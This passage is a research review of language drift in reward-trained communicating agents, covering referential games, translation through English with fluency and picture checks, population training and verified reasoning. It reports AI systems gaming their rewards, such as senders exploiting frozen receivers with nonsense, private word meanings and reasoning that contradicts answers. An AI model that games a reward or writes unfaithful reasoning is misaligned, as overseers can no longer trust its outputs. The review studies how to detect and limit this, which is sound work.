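Both agents first learned to imitate human dialogues, and the training then shifted gradually to reward. The reward-trained pair clearly beat the supervised pair at finding the picture. The questioner had shifted to the kinds of questions that its partner answered well. Das and colleagues rightly present this as good teamwork, but an agent that fits its questions to one partner's strengths may do less well with another.

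In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) put people in the questioner's place. Each person asked the bot nine questions, then clicked on pictures from a pool until they found the right one. Across 560 games, people needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the supervised bot and 7.19 with the reward-trained one, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p=0.44$). They also rated the two bots about equally on accuracy, fluency and four other qualities. Teams of two bots, by contrast, improved from 5.6 guesses to 4.7 with reward training.

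The team's gain did not carry over to people, as later work often notes, but the results do not show that the answerer had learned a private language. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested mixed pairs of bots. With the supervised questioner, switching to the reward-trained answerer changed the average only from 5.6 to 5.3, and with the reward-trained questioner it made no difference. Nearly all of the improvement came from the questioner, which is the agent that people replaced. A fair test of whether the gain reaches people would have a person answer the questioner, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

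### One questioner, three answerers

In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) saw much more obvious drift in the same game. For example, one of their two bots asked "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the other replied "you couldn't be late teens, his". They argue that people keep to a common language because they have to talk to many others, and a separate code for each would be very inefficient.

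So they trained one questioner with three answerers, or three questioners with one answerer. All the agents in a role started from the same pretrained weights. For each batch of pictures, the program chose a random member of the trio to play with the single partner, and both agents updated their weights as usual. Sixty-one people then ranked the dialogues from four systems on 102 pictures, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The last column measures how highly the answerer ranked a person's answer among 100 candidates, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and involves no human judges.

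| Training | Question grammar | Answer grammar | Answer relevance | Human answer retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues only | 2.16 | 2.20 | 2.09 | 0.610 |
| Reward, one pair | 3.67 | 3.75 | 3.77 | 0.459 |
| Reward, one questioner and three answerers | 2.24 | 2.05 | 2.28 | 0.601 |
| Reward, three questioners and one answerer | 1.91 | 1.98 | 1.84 | 0.590 |

The single pair was far behind on every measure, while the small communities were about level with the supervised agents. The communities also kept the benefit of reward training. The supervised agents' picture guesses got worse as a dialogue went on, but those of all the reward-trained agents held steady.

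Fewer updates can't fully explain the reduced drift. All the systems trained for the same length of time, so each member of a trio got only about a third of the updates, which alone would mean less drift. But the lone agent on the other side got the full number and still ranked better on grammar than its counterpart in the single pair. The questioner with three answerers ranked 2.24 against 3.67, and the answerer with three questioners ranked 1.98 against 3.75. The lone agents may still have benefited from having partners that changed more slowly.

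The signalling game does not fully explain this result either. In that game, a second instructor protects the executor only if its task pushes the executor in the opposite direction, whereas here all the partners had the same task and the same starting weights. A likely reason for the result is that random differences in training changed each partner in a slightly different way, so a private expression shared with one failed with the others. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure this. Their judges also did not play the game, so the rankings do not measure pragmatic drift.

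### Keeping the partners different

If small differences between partners keep meanings from flipping, a community could lose this protection over time as all its members learn the same private code. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, make this argument against training a fixed population together for a long time, and propose to keep adding new members.

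Their method stores past senders and receivers in a buffer. A "meta-receiver" trains with all the stored senders, and a "meta-sender" with all the stored receivers. This training uses MAML, a method that looks for starting weights from which one small update is enough to do well with a given partner. If $L_S(\varphi)$ is the error of a receiver with weights $\varphi$ when it plays with sender $S$, the method minimizes

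$$\sum_{S}L_S\big(\varphi-\alpha\nabla L_S(\varphi)\big),$$

the total error after one step of size $\alpha$ toward each partner. The newest ordinary sender then plays with the improved meta-receiver, which changes its behaviour somewhat, and joins the buffer as a new member. The same happens with the roles exchanged. Human captions also enter every cycle, so the method does not test a population on its own.

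The agents described photographs that a receiver had to find among nine distractors. All the methods had the same 5,000 human captions. Agents that only imitated the captions scored 24.2 on BLEU. Two methods that train a single pair scored 25.6 and 26.1, and a fixed population with meta-learning did no better, at 25.4. A population in which some agents periodically returned to their pretrained weights reached 28.4, and the growing population reached 29.3. The top methods ranked in the same order in a second game, which used German messages about English sentences.

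Gupta and colleagues also trained five populations separately and let their meta-agents play with each other. Accuracy hardly dropped when a sender was paired with a receiver from another run, whereas agents from the fixed populations did noticeably better with their own partners than with partners from other runs. The new method also did better with human partners, both as sender and as receiver. The tests with human senders were somewhat easier than they sound, because the researchers discarded captions that differed too much from the one in the dataset.

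### Is a larger population enough?

Experiments with people have found that larger groups invent simpler and more consistent languages. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, tried to reproduce this with neural networks that started with no human language. A sender used initially meaningless symbols to describe an object with four attributes, and a receiver had to reconstruct the object. When all the agents learned at the same speed, larger populations did not score higher on any of four measures, and they scored lower on some. The measures included how far similar objects got similar messages and how well the agents handled new objects.

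The researchers then gave each agent its own learning speed by varying how often it updated its weights. With this change, larger populations did better. Going from 2 to 20 senders and receivers brought the senders' languages almost fully into agreement and made messages for similar objects more alike, by 22% on average. These populations still did worse than the best of the smallest populations, which had fast senders and slow receivers. Rita and colleagues suspect that a large mixed population helps mainly because it is likely to contain a few slow receivers, and senders must make their messages easy for these receivers to learn.

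The signalling game points in the same direction for keeping a language as theirs does for inventing one. If the instructor learns at speed $a$ and the executor at speed $b$, meanings reverse when

$$\sqrt a\,\big(\theta_E-\tfrac12\big)+\sqrt b\,\big(\theta_I-\tfrac12\big)<0.$$

With equal speeds, this is the earlier condition that the parameters sum to less than 1. But the pair at 0.7 and 0.2 keeps its English meanings if the executor learns at less than four ninths of the instructor's speed. Freezing the receiver, as in the negotiation experiments, is the extreme case of $b=0$. However, a slow or frozen receiver also learns less about the task.

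A newer experiment complicates the idea that larger groups help only if their members vary. In *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), agents again started without any human language. The sender drew a set of straight strokes, and the receiver used them to pick the right picture from ten. Kim trained sixteen separate groups and tested how well a receiver from one group understood a sender from another. For pictures of handwritten digits, success with strangers rose from 22.9% for agents trained alone to 89.8% for groups of 256, compared with about 95% within a group. For small colour photographs, it rose from 15.7% to 46.0% for groups of 64, compared with 60% within a group.

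All of Kim's agents had the same design and learned at the same rate, so these populations were uniform in Rita and colleagues' sense. The medium probably explains much of the difference, because a drawing can resemble the thing it stands for. As the groups grew, the drawings came to look more like the pictures. With arbitrary symbols, separate groups have nothing to converge on. English words are arbitrary too, but pretrained agents share them from the start, which may help in the same way as resemblance. The agents' understanding of strangers did not extend to people, who found the drawings highly abstract even in the largest groups.

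Kim also found that one sender with many receivers, or one receiver with many senders, helped far less than a group in which everyone talks to everyone. The lone agent can stay the same while all the others adapt to it. This is a reason to be cautious about the one-to-three communities of Agarwal and colleagues, whose success may have depended on the agents starting in English.

Separate training runs seem to produce the differences that these methods need, even in current language models. Sullivan and Koller used outcome reward to train copies of one model on the same new task with different random seeds, and the copies became harder for one another to follow. If training included a second reader, a private habit that works for one copy would therefore often fail with another.

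## Translating through English, with pictures as a check

A second reader can also be a model that stays fixed during the game. Lee and colleagues added two such readers to the French–English–German translation game. A language model scored how probable the English was, and an image model scored how well the English fitted a picture.

### A game with an answer key for each step

The two agents first learned separately from translated TED talks, the sender from French to English and the receiver from English to German. They then trained together on Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 pictures with a caption in each language. The sender turned the French caption into an English message $m$, and the receiver learned in the ordinary supervised way to give a high probability to the human German caption $g$. The sender trained by REINFORCE, with the reward

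$$R=\log p_B(g\mid m),$$

where $p_B$ is the probability that the receiver assigns. The human English captions played no part in this joint training.

The captions were useful for measurement, however. Unlike a bargaining message, which has no single right wording, each caption had the same meaning in all three languages. The researchers therefore had a reference translation for every English and German message and could score the two languages separately with BLEU throughout training.

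Training the sender and receiver together raised German BLEU from 16.30 to 24.51 but lowered English BLEU from 27.18 to 12.38. Most of the German gain did not require drift. When the researchers froze the sender and trained only the receiver, German reached 22.37 and the English did not change. Training the sender as well added only about 2 points of German and lowered English by nearly 15. A network that translated directly from French to German reached 30.73, well above both arrangements.

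The size of the drop must depend on details of training, since Noukhovitch and colleagues saw little drift in the same game.

### Lost words and private meanings

For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The word "man" is missing, but the receiver still produced a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table.

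One trained model often wrote "punk" for "child". In the held-out data, it did so for 15 of the 35 human English captions that contained "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have made the link during the game. Their code was not very reliable. From "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline", the receiver correctly described a child at a table, but had the child reading a book instead of eating a snack.

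A garbled message can sometimes convey more than good English does. One French caption described an American football player talking to a coach. The drifted message began "a player football american football american", and the receiver chose the German word for an American football player, although it also turned the coach into another player. A better-trained sender wrote "a football player in white and red talking to a coach", which is close to the human caption, but its receiver translated "football player" as a soccer player.

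Lee and colleagues also counted how many of the words in the human translation the sender produced. On the TED talks, the drifted sender produced only 22% of the instances of "to" and 57% of the determiners, such as "the". They suggest that the sender gained most by passing on content and could neglect grammar. They give no figures for the sender before joint training, so we can compare training methods but can't tell how many function words the sender lost.

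Current language models also leave out small words. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared AI-written text with paraphrases made by translating it into Japanese and back. Most frontier models left out the optional "that" in phrases like "the house that the contractors built" more often than the paraphrases did. When they fine-tuned a model with a length penalty, its wording became shorter and less humanlike. Pressure to be brief cannot explain Lee and colleagues' earlier result, because their sender had no such penalty and tended to write too much.

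### Two additions to the reward

To keep the messages in English, Lee and colleagues tried adding a fluency term to the sender's reward:

$$R^{\text{LM}}=\log p_B(g\mid m)+\beta_{\text{LM}}\log p_{\text{LM}}(m).$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability of the message under a fixed language model. This resembles the KL penalty, but unlike the reference model in that penalty, this language model does not take the French sentence as input.

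The other addition uses the picture $i$ that belongs to the caption:

$$R^{\text{G}}=\log p_B(g\mid m)+\beta_{\text{G}}\log p_{\text{G}}(i\mid m).$$

Grounding comes from a retrieval model trained beforehand to match pictures with human captions. It supplies $p_{\text{G}}$, which is high when the message picks out the right picture. Because the retrieval model learned what "punk" means from those captions, the two agents cannot change that meaning by agreeing on another.

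The researchers tried four language models, with and without the picture term. The table gives BLEU averaged over three runs.

| Text used to train the language model | English, no picture | English, with picture | German, no picture | German, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 12.38 | 14.20 | 24.51 | 26.23 |
| WikiText103 (Wikipedia articles) | 21.63 | 23.65 | 26.88 | 27.87 |
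| MS COCO (picture captions) | 25.05 | 26.24 | 27.66 | 27.86 |
| Flickr30k (picture captions) | 24.85 | 25.99 | 27.60 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 24.75 | 27.67 | 28.08 |

The fluency term produced most of the improvement, raising English BLEU by 9 to 13 points. Pictures added between 1 and 2 points in every row. Lee and colleagues found all of these differences statistically significant, but they tested sentences from only one run of each kind, so their test didn't account for variation between runs. With pictures alone, English BLEU had a standard deviation of 1.58 across runs, nearly as large as the gain of 1.82.

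The choice of text for the language model mattered more than the pictures. A model trained on captions kept the English closer to the human version without pictures (25.05) than a model trained on Wikipedia did with pictures (23.65). The picture check also depended on captions. The researchers trained the retrieval model on Flickr30k, the source of Multi30k's pictures, so it had probably seen human English captions for many of the same pictures. Lu and colleagues object that grounding needs an extra labelled dataset. They tested two remedies without pictures on this game: continued training on human data and seeded iterated learning.

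Every constrained pair beat the unconstrained one in both English and German. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, the sender has an enormous number of possible messages to search by trial and error, and the constraints probably helped by ruling out most of them.

### What each check misses

The fluency term favours common words. A word with a probability of 1 in 10 under the language model lowers the reward by $2.3\,\beta_{\text{LM}}$, and a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 lowers it by $9.2\,\beta_{\text{LM}}$. A sender can therefore raise its reward by leaving out a rare, informative word or replacing it with a common one.

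The messages fit this account. With the fluency term alone, the sender used 2,438 different tokens on the held-back captions, down from 2,867 before joint training. It overused the most frequent tokens, especially quotation marks, which are common in text used to train language models but rare in captions. On the TED talks, it produced far more of the function words in the human translations, but hardly more of the nouns (39%, up from 38%) and fewer of the adjectives (21%, down from 32%). Its message for the man at the table was "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. The message left out the jacket's colour, and so did the German translation.

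Adding the pictures brought back "black jacket" and raised the share of adjectives to 33%. Lee and colleagues saw some private meanings like "punk" with the fluency term alone, but none with both terms. The agents trained with both terms wrote English closer to the human captions than those trained with the fluency term alone, but scored slightly worse on fluency, so fluency was a misleading measure of drift here.

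Pictures alone have the opposite weakness, because they do little to protect grammar. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) later reported this problem in a captioner rewarded only for its score from CLIP, a widely used model for matching pictures with text. The captioner often repeated words and made other grammatical errors. The remedy was to train CLIP's text encoder to recognize captions with repeated, missing or shuffled words, and to add the resulting grammar score to the reward. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) likewise describes CLIP as matching a bag of words to a picture and disregarding syntax.

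BLEU also penalizes bad word order, so the English score of 14.20 may understate how much the pictures helped with meaning. Lee and colleagues do not report a separate measure of meaning for that condition.

### The cap on message length

In early runs, the English messages became extremely long. The sender was not rewarded for producing the token that ends a sentence, so it kept repeating itself. Lee and colleagues cut off every message at the length of the French caption so that BLEU would reflect the wording and not fall because of extra words alone. But failing to stop is also a departure from English, and the cap hides it in all of their results.

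Lu and colleagues ran the game both ways, using the Gumbel-softmax method instead of REINFORCE. Their sender started with an English BLEU of 29.39 and ended at 23.41 with the cap and 14.5 without it. German BLEU was almost the same, at 26.94 and 27.11. (In their text they give a smaller drop without the cap, 10.2 points instead of 14.9, but that is still well above the 6.0 points with it.)

Some of the hidden drift is harmless. One uncapped message reads "men wearing blue uniforms sitting in a bus", followed by a row of full stops. Other messages break down into fragments such as "thththththththdeacdeaacc", from a caption about a man climbing a rock wall. Image-retrieval accuracy also fell without the cap, from 18.9% to 9.7%, so the difference is not just an artifact of BLEU. But the rows of full stops may have lowered retrieval accuracy too.

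### Which tasks offer an outside check

A picture is a useful check because it exists independently of the conversation, and a fixed model can compare it with the ordinary meaning of the agents' words. Other games allow a similar check on some of what the agents say. In the strategy game, a program can test whether "build archer" leads to an archer. In the bargaining game, it can test whether "Deal" comes before an agreement, but it has nothing to compare an appeal to fairness with.

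Even reasoning about images contains statements that images cannot verify. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic check of each reasoning step against the output of object detectors and similar tools. On average, the check could not verify 14.2% of the steps, most often because they made abstract claims (42% of these steps) or involved objects hidden from view (31%). The method leaves such steps out of its scores, so a reward built on it would not constrain their wording.

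A check also has to stay reliable when a model is trained against it. *Translation with Thought* (2026) rewarded a translation model using only a learned score for similarity of meaning. The score rose while BLEU fell, because the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. Combining the learned score with BLEU in the reward improved both. As in Lee and colleagues' game, two checks with different weaknesses worked better than one.

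Some newer training methods use the same setup as the older games. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one model translate a sentence into another language and back, and the reward compares only the returned sentence with the original. As in Lee and colleagues' game, the intermediate translation isn't scored, so a model that copied the original both times would get a perfect score.

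*CapRL* (2025) rewards a captioner when a separate language model, which cannot see the picture, correctly answers questions about it from the caption. This is close to a referential game with a receiver already trained on English. As long as the receiver stays fixed, a caption that calls a child a "punk" should lead it to wrong answers.

### Checking reasoning against images

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) report the closest modern counterpart to the translation result. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about pictures, rewarding it for giving the right answer and using the required format. Over 1,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the model concluded "lamp" in its reasoning and then answered "box". About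 27% of its claims about what the pictures showed were wrong.

The reasoning was still in readable, grammatical English, so this resembles the mismatch between words and actions that Lu and colleagues call functional drift.

Kancheti and colleagues then required the model to meet minimum average scores in three areas: agreement between reasoning and answer, truth of each sentence about the picture, and accuracy of the boxes it drew around objects. Each requirement $k$ has a weight $\lambda_k$ in training, which changes after each batch by

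$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\lambda_k+\eta\,(\tau_k-\bar c_k),$$

within fixed limits. Here $\tau_k$ is the minimum, $\bar c_k$ is the batch's average score and $\eta$ sets the speed. A requirement gains weight while the model falls short of it and loses weight once the model meets it. The first two scores count only responses with correct answers, since the model could otherwise satisfy them with coherent reasoning toward a wrong answer.

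Contradictions fell to 1.7%, the share of correct visual claims rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, and accuracy reached 67.2%. The agreement requirement alone reduced contradictions even further, to 0.5%, so the pictures were not needed to remove them. Accuracy with that requirement alone reached 66.2%, and adding the two requirements about the pictures raised it by one point.

Other models judged agreement and visual truth. The researchers used a different judge for the final evaluation, so the results are less likely to reflect only what the first judge scored highly.

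A more mechanical check is possible if the model has to mark where objects are in the picture. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, trained a model to write coordinates next to the objects it mentioned. When the coordinates describe boxes, each object's score is the area covered by both the model's boxes and the correct ones, divided by the area covered by either. Adding this score to the reward improved accuracy on all six tests, for example from 34.9% to 37.7% on spatial questions that need several steps. Results were mixed with single points instead of boxes, perhaps because any point inside the object gets the same score.

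This reward scores the coordinates. A small model matches object names to the correct answers, but nothing checks the sentences between them. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) targets the prose more directly by rewarding a video model when its reasoning includes accurate and relevant visual details.

Accurate reasoning text may still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes this point about models that control robots. If the written reasoning determines the action, the two must be consistent. But consistency doesn't prove that the reasoning determined the action, because a model can choose its action in some other way and still produce a matching explanation.

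### Checking reasoning by running code or proofs

Programs offer a stricter check than pictures because running one gives an exact record of what happened. *ExecVerify* (2026) uses this record to reward a model for correctly identifying which statement runs next and what value or type a variable has.

*Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses such records at an earlier stage, supervised training. Training directly on the raw records could harm the trained model's other reasoning, so a language model first rewrites each record as a person might explain it, keeping the exact values. The resulting examples are in natural English and grounded in what the code did, the same combination Lee and colleagues wanted from their two constraints.

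For mathematics, the check can come from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the result of Lean's check on each step of a proof as part of the reward. The model cannot give a Lean command a private meaning, because Lean's rules determine what the command does. But many people who could follow an explanation in English cannot read Lean code.

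Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, tried to keep both. Their model explains each step in English and adds a short formal record of the conclusion, the rule it used and the earlier steps it relied on. A prover checks the records. A right answer gets a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails.

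On hard logic problems, a model rewarded only for its answer and format got 91.3% right, but only 22.0% of its responses combined a right answer with valid reasoning. With the formal check, the figures were 93.0% and 76.1%. Requiring full Lean proofs worked much less well, with 33.1% valid. The model was too small to write them reliably, and the few that ran often consisted of one general-purpose command that had little to do with the English reasoning.

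The prover reads only the formal records, so the English beside them could still drift without losing any reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the records may not cover all of the reasoning, and they used another language model to judge whether the whole argument was valid. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) faces the same limit when checking reasoning after a model has written it. Its system turns the reasoning into a form that a program can check for arithmetic errors and missing steps, but a language model still makes the judgments of meaning that cannot be mechanized.

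## Describing images to human listeners

To test directly whether people understand an agent's messages, Lazaridou and colleagues gave human players messages from senders that described pictures. They then compared how often the players and the senders' own trained receivers picked the right picture.

### Two similar pictures

The pictures came from Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 synthetic scenes, many showing two children called Mike and Jenny. Each scene has about six captions written by people. The receiver had to tell the sender's target from one distractor, and both agents got a reward of 1 if the receiver chose correctly and −1 if it didn't. The main tests used 1,000 difficult pairs of similar pictures. Guessing would give a success rate of 0.50.

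People first played both roles, with the sender limited to the target picture's existing captions. When the sender picked a caption at random, without seeing the distractor, the listener chose the right picture 81% of the time. This rose to 97% when the sender saw both pictures before choosing a caption. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but the results suggest that good English alone is not enough and that a sender can do much better by choosing what to mention.

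All the senders that used English started from a captioner, a network that had learned from the human captions to describe a single picture. The researchers tried three ways of adding reward:

- *Fine-tuning* continued to train the captioner on the reward alone, with or without a KL penalty.
- *Mixed training* optimized the reward and the captioning objective together, with a low or a high weight on captioning.
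- *Reranking* left the captioner unchanged and trained a second network to choose among its captions.

For comparison, another sender started with no English and invented a code from 100 symbols. Each sender had trained with a receiver that was learning at the same time. The table gives success rates on the difficult pairs, with 400 human judgements per sender.

| Sender | Trained receiver | People |
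|---|---|---|
| Captioner without reward (most probable word at each step) | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Invented language | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Mixed training, captioning weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Mixed training, captioning weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Reranking, product of experts | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Reranking, noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.86 |

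The invented language worked best with a trained receiver but was useless to people. More surprisingly, fine-tuning and mixed training left the captioner less useful to people than it was before any reward training.

The KL penalty recovered less than half of what fine-tuning had lost, although it repaired most of the grammar. Under a separate language model, the average log-probability of a message was −442 without the penalty and −11.75 with it, compared with −8.63 for the original captioner. One message from the penalized sender was "mike is sitting on the tent", which is fluent but wrong. In mixed training, the higher captioning weight also made the English more probable, but it did not help people. (With 400 judgements per sender, the difference between 0.71 and 0.69 could easily be chance.)

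The fine-tuned sender did not receive the distractor as input, because the captioner it was built from could take only one picture. Reward could teach it which kinds of description usually work, but not how the two pictures in a given pair differed. This explains why it had little to gain from fine-tuning, but not why it did worse than the original captioner, which also lacked access to the distractor.

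### Choosing among a frozen captioner's sentences

In reranking, the frozen captioner samples 20 captions for the target. The reranker, which also takes the distractor as input, chooses one, and REINFORCE changes only the reranker's weights. He and colleagues similarly separated strategy from wording in negotiation, but their manager chose from a short list of moves, while the reranker chooses among whole sentences.

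The noisy-channel reranker scores a caption $m$ for target $t$ by

$$p_{\text{pick}}(t\mid m)\;p_{\text{cap}}(m\mid t).$$

The sender scores a caption by multiplying its own estimate of how likely a receiver is to pick the target after reading the caption by the captioner's probability for the caption. Suppose the captioner gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.3 and "Jenny is holding a ball" a probability of 0.2. If Mike has a hat in both pictures, the receiver can only guess after reading the first caption, so its score is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If only the target shows Jenny with a ball, the sender's estimate for the second caption might be 0.95. Its score would then be 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, higher than the first caption's even though the captioner considers it less probable.

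*Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) had already combined a speaker model with a listener model similarly. People found the right picture 81% of the time with this system and 69% with earlier methods. The noisy-channel sender differs mainly in learning its model of the listener from the reward.

The other reranker, called a product of experts, replaces $p_{\text{pick}}$ with a more general learned score for how well a caption suits the pair of pictures. The version in the table ignores the captioner's probability once the 20 captions have been drawn. This reranker did better than the noisy channel with its trained receiver (0.92 against 0.83) but worse with people (0.81 against 0.86). This may be because the noisy channel compares a caption with each picture separately, so a caption scores well only if its words fit the target better than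 the distractor. The product of experts first merges the two pictures into one list of numbers, which could leave more room for arbitrary associations. Lazaridou and colleagues did not test this explanation. Of the senders in the table, only the noisy channel beat the plain captioner with people by a statistically significant margin.

Reranking limits drift by construction. A caption that the captioner produces with probability $p$ appears among 20 samples with probability at most $20p$, so no selection rule can make it more than 20 times as probable. The KL divergence from the captioner is therefore at most $\ln 20\approx3.0$. For a reranker that always takes the highest-scoring of $n$ samples, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a tighter limit of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 2.05 for 20 samples. A KL penalty sets no such limit, because a large enough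 gain in reward can outweigh it.

Some drift is still possible within that limit, because a captioner's random samples include some false sentences and a reranker can learn from reward to favour them. The picture-describing agent that used "tree" for the ground was a product-of-experts reranker, and one of its messages was "the tent is in the tree".

### The cost of freezing

Freezing the captioner limits the sender to sentences the captioner could already produce. By the same arithmetic, if the most useful sentence has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it appears among 20 samples only about 2% of the time, and reward never makes the captioner more likely to produce it.

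This was a mild restriction for a captioner trained on the same kind of scenes. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to do poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples may not fit the situation. Drawing more samples helps, but the number needed can be large. Suppose an ideal sender would make its messages up to $M$ times as probable as the frozen model does. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that choosing the best of $N$ samples comes close to the ideal when $N$ is a few times $M$. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) cites a lower bound showing that any method limited to the frozen model's samples needs on the order of $M$ of them to imitate the ideal sender closely, which is impractical when $M$ is a million.

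Better candidates helped in the picture game too. When the rerankers chose among human captions of the target instead of the captioner's samples, success with human listeners rose from 0.81 to 0.93 for the product of experts and from 0.86 to 0.88 for the noisy channel.

### Private meanings in true human sentences

Human captions also let researchers look for pragmatic drift on its own. If the sender can only choose among sentences that people wrote about the target, every message is fluent and true. Any private meaning must then come from which sentence the sender chooses and how the receiver responds to it.

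Lazaridou and colleagues ran this test with the product-of-experts reranker and a receiver that learned alongside it. Both agents processed pictures with a vision network already trained to recognize objects in photographs. To vary how much of the agents the reward could change, the researchers either froze these networks or let them keep training.

| Parts that reward could change, besides the receiver's other layers | Trained receiver | People | Gap |
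|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and sender's vision | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Reranker and both agents' vision | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

In this test, the sentence "Mike has a hat" was true of both pictures but led the trained receiver to the right one. That example alone is weak evidence, since a receiver that guessed would also be right half the time. The gap across the test pairs is better evidence, because it grew by 12 percentage points as more of the agents could adapt.

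When a sender has several captions to choose from, the choice itself can carry information. For example, a sender might tend to pick captions about clothing when the target is the darker picture. A receiver that learns this habit can respond to "hat" by choosing the darker picture, even if both pictures contain hats. Training the vision networks probably makes such habits easier to form, because a trainable network can learn to detect any visual difference that helps the sender and receiver succeed, including differences that no one would connect with the words. A frozen network supplies features that were useful for recognizing objects.

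Two thirds of the growth in the gap came from the receiver getting better, and one third from people getting worse. People lost only 4 points, which is close to what chance could produce if each condition had 400 judgements, as in the main comparison. Some loss is to be expected, though, because a sender that chooses captions to fit a convention it shares only with the receiver will sometimes pass over one that would have helped a person.

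The gap in the first row is negative because people understand captions better than these small networks do. When a program picked human captions at random, people succeeded 81% of the time, while a receiver trained on such captions succeeded 74% of the time. A sender could therefore develop some private meanings before the gap turned positive, so the change in the gap is more informative than its sign.

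### A receiver that does not learn

If co-adaptation causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to use a receiver that cannot adapt. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a receiver on human captions and then froze it. For each target image, they chose the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions.

At first they used the fixed receiver only to evaluate senders that had trained with other receivers, and it predicted human success well. Its scores differed from people's by about 2 percentage points on average for the English-writing senders in the first table and two variants not shown there. The scores of the senders' own receivers differed from people's by about 11 points. The fixed receiver's predictions were less accurate for senders that chose among human captions, where it scored 5 to 9 points below people.

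The researchers then used it to reward four of the senders. The first column of numbers repeats these senders' earlier results with people, after training with a receiver that was also learning.

| Sender | People, learning receiver | People, fixed receiver | Fixed receiver's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Mixed training, captioning weight 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
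| Product of experts | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Noisy channel | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Training with the fixed receiver improved the fine-tuned sender and the product of experts by 5 or 6 points. It made little difference to the noisy channel and did not improve mixed training. The fine-tuned captioner was still slightly worse for people than one with no reward training.

The fixed receiver's estimates were also less accurate for senders that trained on its rewards. It overestimated these four senders' success with people by 6.5 points on average, and by 12 points for mixed training, compared with an average of 1.5 points when they trained with other receivers. As with the frozen negotiation partner, a sender can learn to exploit a receiver that never changes.

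The exploitation can be extreme. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) trained senders to pick out one of three pictures of coloured shapes for a frozen receiver. With a vocabulary of 51,000 tokens, a sender reached 94% accuracy on new games with that receiver but 36%, barely above chance, with another receiver trained on different examples of the same language. Only 1% of its tokens came from the vocabulary of shapes and colours. The receiver had learned from sensible descriptions but also responded to nonsense with great confidence, so the sender learned nonsense that earned reward. Averaging the predictions of up to 30 separately trained receivers narrowed the gap, because the receivers disagreed about unfamiliar messages, but about half of the sender's tokens were still off-topic. These senders learned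 only from the receiver's responses, with no captions to imitate, so they had much less to keep them close to English than the captioners did.

A frozen receiver does not always protect grammar either. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a sender when a frozen question-answering model could answer questions from its summary of a passage. With an added penalty for length, the summaries became telegraphic and lost their function words. A penalty for text to which the receiver assigned low probability avoided this.

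### When machine and human readers differ from the start

A receiver may read a message differently from a person even when no sender has been trained to exploit it. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni et al., 2022) paired an existing captioner with an existing image-retrieval model it had never trained with. The task was to use a caption to pick out a video frame from ten nearly identical ones. One set of items was chosen so that the retrieval model got exactly half right with machine-written captions. People given the same captions got 12.8% right, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With human-written captions, people got 54.3% right and the model got 16.3%.

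The researchers' choice of items exaggerates the contrast. On the full set, the model scored 27.9% with machine captions and 17.4% with human ones. The captioner and the retrieval model also both used image encoders from CLIP, which may have given them something in common. To show that reward training caused drift, researchers need to measure the gap between the machine receiver and people before training as well as after.

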